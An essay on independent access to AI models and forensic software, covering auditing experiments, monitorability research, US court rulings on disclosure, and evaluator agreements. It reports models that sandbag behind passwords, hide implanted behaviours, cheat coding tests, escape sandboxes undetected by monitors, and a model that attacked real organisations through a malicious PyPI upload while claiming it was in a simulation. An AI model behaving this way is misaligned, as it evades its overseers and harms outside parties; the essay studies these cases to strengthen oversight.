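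Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small set of examples. It is especially useful for revealing an ability that the model conceals. A model may fail a test on a dangerous task because it lacks the skill or because it is performing below its ability, and its answers can look the same in both cases. If training on one or two worked examples sharply raises its score, it probably had the skill already.

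Training data can show why a model does well on a test. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 400 of them were in the training data. The model gets 95 percent of those right from memory but only 60 percent of the others. Its overall score is 74 percent, and an auditor who can only send queries has no easy way to tell that it scores 60 percent on new questions. An auditor who can search the training data can find the 400 questions and leave them out.

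Internal logs record what a model did on particular occasions, including in situations no auditor thought to test. They can show, for example, that a model attacked a real company during a supposedly isolated exercise.

### Experiments that vary the access

In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scores models during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams that did not know the objective searched for it, and three found it. Those three had both the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The result fits Casper's argument, but it comes from only four teams and does not show how much the weights contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data.

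The auditors did badly in a harder contest later that year. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one group of researchers, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they performed below their actual ability in tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the researchers gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse a second group acting as auditors.

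The auditors first had 160 person-hours to query the models, read transcripts and apply probes to the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly: they missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Their probes detected a real sandbagger but also responded to the odd habits, and the auditors could not tell which signals to trust. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, they could fine-tune the models and classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

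Fine-tuning was nevertheless the most effective method. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved harmless models too, which made the two groups hard to tell apart. An auditor could accept that ambiguity when measuring a model's capability, but not when accusing a developer of hiding something. The contest also included only one team of auditors, and the models' makers were trying to fool them, so it is a poor guide to how often auditors would miss accidental faults.

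Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run.

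| Tools available to the agent | Access it needs | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Queries | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus starting the model's answer for it | Queries with control over the full text | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | Queries with control over the full text | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue text outside a conversation | Queries with control over the full text | 58.0% |
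| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

In the three rows with the best results, a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that used activations helped only with some models. For those that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing, the average success rate rose from 40.2 percent with chat alone to 46.9 percent. With the stronger training against confessing, access to activations made results about 3.5 points worse. The agent often had useful evidence and failed to follow it up. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers. An analysis of its activations pointed to the format of programming tests, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.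 Honesty steering made results worse because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

A developer could cite these results to argue that auditors do not need the weights. That argument has some force, but the query methods that worked best gave the agent control over all the text that the model processed, which an ordinary chat account does not offer. In Anderson's case, too, the defence could run TrueAllele and change its settings, which was much more than seeing its results. The 58 percent also somewhat overstates how well queries work. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and asking such a model to continue a document is an obvious way to bring that material out. An auditor with access to the training data could have read the documents. For the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

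The agent was also a small model, since surpassed by newer ones, and a better agent might learn more from the activations. The experiments so far support giving auditors full control over queries and the ability to fine-tune the model, but the evidence for giving them activations is mixed. The real-world value of training data is harder to judge, because a developer's data may contain trillions of words and no document that describes the fault.

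### What logs add

Experiments run before release cannot show an auditor what a model did later. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* separates auditing before release from monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Logs matter most for monitoring and investigation.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository from which programmers install Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's database. Anthropic's pre-release testing had not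 predicted this because it had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved by permitted means.

The company had found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. That search missed some transcripts from models with internet access. In August, the company was gathering material for an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Before METR had read anything, staff noticed the missed transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. The company then searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as severe. An auditor who receives only the logs a developer has selected would inherit any mistake in the developer's search.

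The transcripts also included the models' visible reasoning, the text a model writes as it works through a task. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. In July the company accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said it believed.

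Two experiments led to the change. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results it had received from the internet, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. In the original log, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 percent of its actions.

The researchers also restarted the model from points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they restarted it just before it committed to the PyPI plan, stronger signs of a real target raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. The share in which it went on to act outside the test stayed at about 45 percent. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and it still looked for a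 simulated way to upload it in 22 percent of those runs.

Someone with only the transcript could not have tested the model's excuse, because the restart experiment required the log, the ability to edit it and a working copy of the same model version. The need for that copy is a practical reason to require developers to keep old versions, which Cybergenetics had not done with TrueAllele. Activations added less evidence. They weakly suggested that the model was less sure of the simulation than it wrote, but one of the tools can produce false explanations, and the company trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more.

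Written reasoning can also mislead an automated reader. In the company's tests, new monitors that scan transcripts for reckless behaviour caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. An auditor who uses AI to search millions of logs could make the same mistake, so the search should also examine actions separately from the explanations given for them.

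### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

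*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes a study in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A log of a 40-minute problem might therefore contain the answer but not how the model reached it. When researchers told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning, recent models did so more reliably than older ones, but even the recent ones struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The study did not measure how often models leave things out without being told to.

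A third test measured how much a monitor can detect from the log of actions alone. Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16 percent of all runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

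OpenAI's research suggests that the trend will continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without written steps. Later stages of training can increase a model's control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but reasoning without written steps is a by-product of better text prediction, which every developer is seeking. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the changes seen in UK AISI's tests were happening faster than they had expected.

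An agreement that gives auditors access to reasoning logs may therefore become less useful with each new model. Records of actions will still show which systems a model contacted and which files it changed. To learn why, auditors will depend more on restarting and editing runs, and on analyzing activations, though the tools for this are still unreliable.

### AI reviewers and the eight-and-a-half-year estimate

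Source code has become easier to inspect over the same period. Perlin estimated that reading TrueAllele's 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years, assuming one person read ten lines an hour. An auditor can now have many copies of an AI model read the code at once. At Perlin's pace, 100 copies working around the clock would finish in about a week, and AI models read much faster than that. Recognising a fault that depends on several distant parts of the program is harder than reading the code.

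AI can also prove that code has certain properties. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and its partner Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. A formal proof is a chain of logical steps that a computer checks. It covers every input within stated limits, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

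The proofs are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the programs finish normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. They apply to 239 specified starting points in the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

An attempt to prove that the Alcotest's program had no memory errors should have failed at the overflow, even if nobody had thought to test a third breath. But FST could have passed the same check, because it ran normally when it dropped a locus. A genotyping program that omits the factor of 2 could also pass, because it returns a plausible number without crashing.

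Software engineers call faults of this kind logic bugs, because the program runs but breaks the rules it should follow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It describes four ways of using language models to find them, the simplest of which worked best. For a defence expert, asking an AI model to compare the code with the published method may therefore be more useful than a proof that the program never crashes.

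A stronger kind of proof could show that a program calculates the right formula for every input, but someone would first have to state that formula precisely. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how this can go wrong when AI writes both the statement and the proof. One AI system had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The system declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement had a valid proof, but that proof was worthless as evidence for the original claim.

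Tolmach and Klaus also cite a test in which AI models wrote mathematical descriptions of real programs. The descriptions scored close to 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have a reason to stress the need for experts, but their examples come from other people's research. One remedy they suggest is to run the description and the original program on the same inputs and compare the results, which is close to the parallel calculation that revealed most of the known STRmix faults.

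For DNA software, the formula would have to come from someone who had not derived it from the code, so the requirements document that Buckleton wrote for STRmix would not qualify. Even a proof based on the published formula would not show that the program's random sampling ran long enough in a particular case, or that the laboratory entered the right allele frequencies.

The terms of inspection would also have to change, because the ban on devices that Cybergenetics wanted in Pickett would rule out any AI reviewer. A court could instead allow an AI reviewer on the stand-alone computer that holds the code, using a model that runs without an internet connection. The code would never leave the room, and the expert could spend the time checking the reviewer's findings.

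Proofs could show that the short program that multiplies a language model's weights never crashes and does its arithmetic correctly. They can't yet rule out that the model flatters its users or hides an ability, because nobody has managed to state the absence of these behaviors as a condition that a proof checker could test.

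## 2016 to 2026: court orders to open machine-learning systems

Nobody can yet prove that a trained model behaves well, so anyone who doubts its output needs access to the model or to records about it. US courts have ruled on requests for such access since at least 2016, when a Wisconsin defendant objected to a risk score calculated by a secret method. New Jersey courts later considered requests for information about facial recognition. Authors and news publishers have also used civil suits to inspect OpenAI's training data and obtain ChatGPT conversations.

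### Loomis: a warning instead of access

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to eluding an officer and no contest to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its measures, and the judge relied on the rating, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

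In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether the secrecy of a risk-scoring program's method had denied the defendant due process by preventing him from challenging the calculation. All seven justices ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the information used for the score, which came from his own answers and his criminal record. The trial judge had also given independent reasons for the sentence, a point that the program's vendor, equivant, stressed in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*.

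Checking the inputs does not reveal how much each one counts. Suppose a program labels anyone with 8 or more points high risk. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests scores 9 if youth adds 5 points and each arrest adds 2, but only 7 if youth adds 3. The inputs are correct in both cases, but only someone who knows how many points each one adds can tell whether those amounts are reasonable.

The justices required a written warning to judges who receive a COMPAS score, but did not order disclosure. One caution in the warning, according to the legal-technology company CloudNine, is that the developer has invoked secrecy to prevent disclosure of how the program weighs factors and determines scores. The warning may make a judge more careful, but a judge can't tell from it whether the score is too high or too low.

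Loomis had as strong an interest in his liberty as Pickett did, yet he got no access. One difference is that he was challenging a sentence, and judges may consider much more at sentencing than a jury may hear at trial. The New Jersey judges in Pickett had to decide whether evidence was reliable enough for a jury, so they had reason to want the code examined first.

### Arteaga: source code for a facial recognition search

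In November 2019 a man stole $8,950 from a store in West New York, New Jersey, and hit an employee with a pistol. Detectives sent a still from the surveillance footage to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York City police. A detective there picked a new still, ran a facial recognition search and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees then chose his picture from sets of six photographs, although one of the employees had not been present during the robbery.

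A facial recognition program converts a face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for each photograph in a database. It returns a list of the most similar faces, ranked by score. Developers train it on many images, correcting it when it wrongly pairs or separates faces. The operator also affects the result by choosing the still image to search, sometimes editing it, and deciding which face on the list to forward.

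The size of the database also matters. If a stranger's photograph has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring as high as a true match would, a search of 10,000 photographs would return such a stranger about one time in ten, and a search of 5 million would return about 50. A defendant can't tell how surprising a high score is without knowing both the error rate and the number of photographs searched.

Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items, including the source code. Prosecutors supplied two of them, the matching photograph with its score and the ranked lists of candidates. The trial judge refused the rest, partly because the New York police held them and partly because prosecutors planned to rely on the two eyewitnesses rather than the program. In Pickett, by contrast, an expert was going to present the software's result to the jury.

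The Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) and ordered prosecutors to provide all eleven remaining items, including the source code. The judges acknowledged that *Pickett* concerned expert evidence but applied its principles. They reasoned that if the program had picked the wrong man, the real robber would not have been among the photographs and the witnesses could not have chosen him. Information about the program could therefore help Arteaga challenge the identification, criticise the investigation or point to another suspect on the list. The judges still allowed the eyewitness identifications into evidence.

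The appeals court found that Arteaga had shown the "particularized need" that Pickett requires, because his list was specific and an expert had explained why he needed it. The court also treated the New York police as part of the prosecution team, since they had run the search at New Jersey's request and had already handed over some of the results. Prosecutors therefore could not tell Arteaga to subpoena the rest himself. The trial judge could still issue a protective order, review the material privately first or hold a Daubert hearing.

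The ruling is less useful as a precedent on trade secrets than the order for source code suggests, because nobody in the case had claimed that the material was secret. The judges also knew little about the program. They quoted the statement in Pickett that source code may contain "bugs, glitches, and defects" and wrote that the same was true of facial recognition. But a facial recognition program can have flawless code and still confuse two faces because of what it learned in training.

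Arteaga's own expert had written that the data used to train the program were critical to judging its reliability, but Arteaga did not request the training data, the learned weights or a working copy of the program. He did ask which facial measurements the program used and how it weighted them, but modern systems usually learn their own features, so a readable list of measurements may not exist. With a working copy, the defence could have tested how often people known not to be the robber scored as high as Arteaga.

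Arteaga never received the material. According to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), prosecutors told the court they could not provide it, largely because the search had taken place in another state. After nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. Tamar Lerer of the public defender's office, who had argued his appeal, said prosecutors in other cases were also failing to comply and were telling defence lawyers to issue their own subpoenas. Some makers of facial recognition software also require police to sign non-disclosure agreements, which makes disclosure harder to obtain.

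Even so, Arteaga told the Monitor that a fellow detainee in a courthouse cell had said he was going home because of the ruling. If that account is right, an order that prosecutors can't obey may still help a defendant whose case depends heavily on the software.

### Miles: identify the tool first

The New Jersey Supreme Court considered the question in a case that began with a fatal shooting in Jersey City in June 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched footage recorded nearby, recognised a man known as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram username. An officer ran the profile picture through a facial recognition system and reported "a positive match" for Tybear Miles. Miles's sister and former girlfriend later recognised him in other footage, but no witness identified him as the gunman.

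The search results were less certain than the officer's report. One search placed Miles eighth on a list of ten candidates. A second returned five pictures of him as its top five results. In her *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae* (2025), Lerer identified the search programs as products of NEC and Rank One. The defence can use this disagreement even without source code, although the two searches may have used different databases or settings. Prosecutors had not explained where the results came from, and the state police had no record of a request in the case.

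Michael King, a biometrics expert, told the justices that facial recognition systems find similar faces and do not identify a match. Police may also set a low similarity threshold so that the list of candidates is always full. The person ranked eighth may therefore be listed only because the program had to return ten names.

In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), the defendant's lawyer copied the thirteen requests from Arteaga word for word, and the trial judge granted them all. On 24 June, the justices unanimously rejected using the earlier ruling as a checklist. They ordered prosecutors to identify the tools and explain how police had used them, but reversed the order to produce source code and other proprietary information. Miles can request that information again if he supports the request better.

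| Requested information | Arteaga | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| Program's name, maker and version | Ordered | Ordered |
| Source code | Ordered | Not ordered for now |
| Facial measurements used and their weights | Ordered | Depends on whether they are proprietary |
| Error rates and results in NIST tests | Ordered | Ordered, including public documents on error rates |
| Photograph searched and edited copies | Ordered | Ordered |
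| Matching photograph and list of candidates | Already supplied | Partly supplied |
| Explanation of the scores | Ordered | Ordered |
| Information about the database | Ordered | Ordered in general terms |
| Operator's report and qualifications | Ordered | Ordered |

The justices applied the Pickett test to the code. Under that test, the party seeking secrecy must first show good cause, and the defendant must then show a particularised need under four factors. The trial judge had skipped both steps. Miles had no expert declaration like Arteaga's, and his lawyer told the justices, "I don't know that the source code is totally relevant to me."

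Miles strengthens Pickett even though the court denied the defendant the source code. The state's highest court has now applied Pickett's test, in an opinion by Justice Fasciale, who had written Pickett as an appeal judge. The court applied it to a facial recognition program that prosecutors did not plan to mention at trial, so prosecutors can no longer dismiss Pickett as a ruling about TrueAllele alone.

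Its order of steps is also practical. An expert can hardly explain why the code matters before learning which program the police used, how it performs and what data they entered. Once the defence has that information, an odd result may give the expert a specific reason to ask for more.

The drawback is delay. Miles was still in custody in December 2025, according to the cover of Lerer's brief, and the 2026 ruling sent the case back to the trial judge without deciding the question about the code. If prosecutors again fail to obtain what they must disclose, the trial judge must choose a remedy. The justices did not say whether the remedy should include excluding the identifications, so a defendant could still face Arteaga's choice between waiting in jail and pleading guilty.

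### Proposed Rule 707

During New Jersey's litigation over what defendants may inspect, the federal judiciary considered when a jury may see an AI system's output. Proposed Rule 707, as published for comment in August 2025, applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert if it would count as expert testimony when given by a witness. An early version, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, exempted basic scientific instruments.

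The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Supporters included the American College of Trial Lawyers, which argued that parties could otherwise use AI to avoid the scrutiny that human experts face. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association were among those who said this was already happening, especially in criminal cases.

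The Justice Department opposed the rule. In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, it argued that existing rules were enough and warned against creating problems "where few problems currently exist". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the rule's wording, read literally, covers an ordinary computer printout as machine-generated evidence. The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, also thought the rule too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

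In response, the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence", which a federal statute defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to achieve goals set by people. A thermostat arguably fits that definition, so the change doesn't fully answer the complaint about breadth. The redraft also dropped the exception for simple instruments, but it doesn't apply to facts that a judge may accept without proof.

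Commenters disagreed about whether AI evidence should always need an expert to explain it. Some thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The redraft lets a judge accept such tests in place of an expert, but only in exceptional circumstances.

The explanatory note drafted to accompany the rule would matter more to auditors than the rule itself. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules listed questions for judges to consider, including:

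- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it
- whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to it, for example through research licences that are available in practice

The note also advises judges to reject a system's output in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. But a party could overcome this by having an expert describe the training and showing a low error rate in validation studies. This is close to the reasoning in Anderson, except that the note gives independent evaluation some weight, so a developer that wanted its product used in court would have a reason to let outsiders test it.

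The rule would not have helped Arteaga or Loomis even if it had applied in state courts. Prosecutors did not offer Arteaga's facial recognition match as evidence, and Loomis's case concerned sentencing, where the federal rules of evidence mostly do not apply. The rule would mainly be useful against a party that presents an AI system's answer to a jury through a witness who only ran the system.

In May 2026 the committee postponed the redraft until it could hear from technical experts. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, reported that the committee was also studying a survey of nearly 1,000 judges. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) gave 15 October as the date of the meeting with experts. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials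 as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Judges may still use the note's questions when they apply Rule 702, but they are not required to.

### Inspecting training data in civil suits

People who sue an AI developer can get access to its internal material even though their liberty is not at stake. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure entitles each side to information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit.

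The standard for civil discovery is easier to satisfy than the *Nixon* test for a criminal subpoena, because the material need not be admissible. The developer is also a party to the case, so the plaintiff doesn't have to seek the material from a third party that may be beyond the court's reach. Courts usually respond to a trade-secret claim by issuing a protective order, not by refusing disclosure entirely. It can therefore be harder for a defendant facing prison to get a company's code than for a publisher seeking damages.

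The plaintiff needs a legal claim strong enough to survive an early motion to dismiss. In the copyright suits against OpenAI, authors and publishers alleged that the company had copied their works to train its models. The training data were directly relevant because they would show which works the company had copied.

In September 2024 the parties to *In re OpenAI ChatGPT Litigation*, a suit by authors in federal court in California, agreed on how an inspection would work:

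1. The authors' lawyers and experts would go to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, after signing a confidentiality agreement. They would show identification and sign a visitors' log.
2. They would leave phones, cameras and their own computers outside the inspection room.
3. They would examine the data on a secured computer with no connection to the internet or any other network.
4. They could take notes by hand or on a separate computer, but could not copy any training data into them.
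5. They could take their electronic notes away at the end of the day, after copying them to another device under the company's supervision.

These terms resemble those the judges in Pickett found unworkable, but they suit this task better because a lawyer who wants to know whether a novel is in the data can search for a passage and note where it appears. An auditor studying a model's behaviour needs to run the model, as Adams needed to run TrueAllele, and would have limited use for a room where people may only look at files.

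The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI in New York and searched its training data on two virtual machines (simulated computers) that the company provided. In November 2024 the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and some file names, which the publishers needed to trace how OpenAI had used their articles. The publishers' lawyers had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the publishers had requested and denied that any files were lost.

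Whoever was at fault, the inspectors had stored their work on equipment the company controlled. A protocol could prevent this by letting inspectors keep encrypted backups with a neutral custodian, who would not need to be able to read them.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for users. The training data could not show this, so they asked for conversation logs. They first sought 120 million but accepted OpenAI's proposed sample of 20 million. OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that appeared to involve the publishers' works.

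On 7 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing information that identified users. The company objected that 99.99 percent of the conversations were irrelevant to the case and that the order would expose the private conversations of people not involved in it. Wang refused to reconsider in December.

OpenAI's percentage does not show that the sample was useless. If it is correct, the number of relevant conversations would be

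20,000,000 × 0.0001 = 2,000

If the sample is random, that is enough to estimate their share of all conversations to within about 4 percent of its true value. The other conversations are needed to calculate the share. They may also show what else people use ChatGPT for, which bears on OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. Search terms chosen by OpenAI could miss an article that the model had paraphrased.

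The privacy objection is stronger. Removing names and addresses does not always hide the identity of a person who has described an unusual illness or a family dispute in detail. Wang relied on three protections together: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI had kept, the company would remove identifying details, and a protective order would limit who could read what remained.

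District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had compared the logs to secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein noted that users had voluntarily given the company their words. The law did not require Wang to choose the least intrusive way to get the information. Stein considered only whether Wang's decision was clearly wrong or contrary to law, so another judge could order a narrower search and also be upheld.

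An auditor could learn a lot from such a sample. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice in one conversation per million, 20 million random conversations would contain about 20 examples. But the publishers received the logs because they had a copyright claim, and their experts could not use the logs to study dangerous advice.

Neither the California inspection protocol nor the New York log order covered model weights, but the civil rules do not exclude weights from discovery. Rule 34 lets a party inspect, copy, test or sample electronic information that the other side controls, which could include running experiments on a model at the developer's premises. A copyright plaintiff who wanted the weights would have to explain why the training data and the model's output were not enough. Someone who claimed that a model had a hidden defect would have a stronger case for access, because experiments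 such as fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary queries miss.

### Confidentiality and settlement

Material from civil discovery rarely reaches the public. A protective order typically limits its use to the lawsuit and requires the parties to return or destroy it afterward. The public has a right to see many documents that judges rely on in their decisions, but not everything the lawyers exchange. Judges can also seal parts of a filing that contain trade secrets.

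An outsider can ask a judge to lift these restrictions, as ProPublica did for FST. But a developer that still earns money from a model would have much better grounds for keeping the model's internals sealed than the city laboratory had for FST, which it no longer used.

Settlement can also end an inspection before anyone publishes a finding. Plaintiffs usually want compensation or a licence, and evidence that would embarrass the developer can increase what it will pay to settle. Both sides may then prefer to keep that evidence confidential. An expert who found a safety problem while searching for copied books would still be bound by the protective order, much as Adams was after his reviews of STRmix, and would need the court's permission to warn anyone outside the case.

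## 2023 to 2026: auditors' access to AI models by contract and by law

Auditors of AI models are rarely parties to a lawsuit, so they cannot use subpoenas or the inspection rules that copyright plaintiffs used against OpenAI. They see only what a developer agrees to show them or what a statute requires the developer to show.

### What a defendant has and an auditor lacks

Corey Pickett could press for TrueAllele's source code because New Jersey was prosecuting him and wanted to use the program's results. He had a constitutional right to a fair trial. The judge already hearing the case could set the terms of an inspection and keep the results from the jury if Cybergenetics refused to cooperate. The judges in Pickett did not decide whether the Constitution itself entitles a defendant to source code, but New Jersey's highest court had cited constitutional rights when it ordered the Alcotest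 inspection.

An auditor who wants to examine a chatbot lacks a criminal defendant's leverage, because the auditor doesn't face prison and there is usually no evidence for a judge to exclude. A developer that refuses access loses some public trust at most. The auditor would also struggle to show the "particularized need" required under Pickett, because that test concerns why one defendant needs certain material for one hearing.

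On the other hand, an audit can protect many people at once, and it can be done before anyone is arrested. If independent auditors had reviewed FST each time New York's laboratory changed the program, they could have found the function that dropped loci before it affected anyone's case. The cost of an audit can also be spread across many users. A $10 million audit of a chatbot with 100 million users costs ten cents per user, whereas Paul Caneiro's lawyers had to pay for every hour of code review from the budget for one defence.

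These are good reasons to want audits, but a court cannot order one just because it would benefit the public. A legislature can require audits, or a developer can agree to them. Developers also have more reason to limit an auditor's access than a defendant's. Pickett wanted one version of one program for one hearing, while an auditor may want to examine every new model for years.

Few people writing about access for AI auditors compare it with the disputes over forensic software. Anthropic likens its outside evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, and one of its critics uses the rules for accountants as a standard. The bank comparison has an obvious weakness, because bank examiners work for the government and the bank can't dismiss them.

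### From tests before release to evaluators on site

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. According to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outsiders assessed GPT-5 on subjects including deception, hacking and planning laboratory biology. Before release, developers often gave such groups only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of the model's weights that was about to go on sale.

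Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late and too narrow. A developer may use a model internally long before selling it, and some of the worst failures could happen then. Apollo cited a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, which arose long before the final checkpoint. Many risks also depend on the developer's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use.

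Evaluators gained wider access in a trial that began in February 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let the nonprofit use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading developer to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

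### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. According to Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. The company encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

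METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic decides whether information falls into one of the categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

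A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each has its own subject and its own list of things it may examine:

| Evaluator | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools, much as the company's own risk teams have them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
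| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well the company's own tests detect deception and similar faults | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models |

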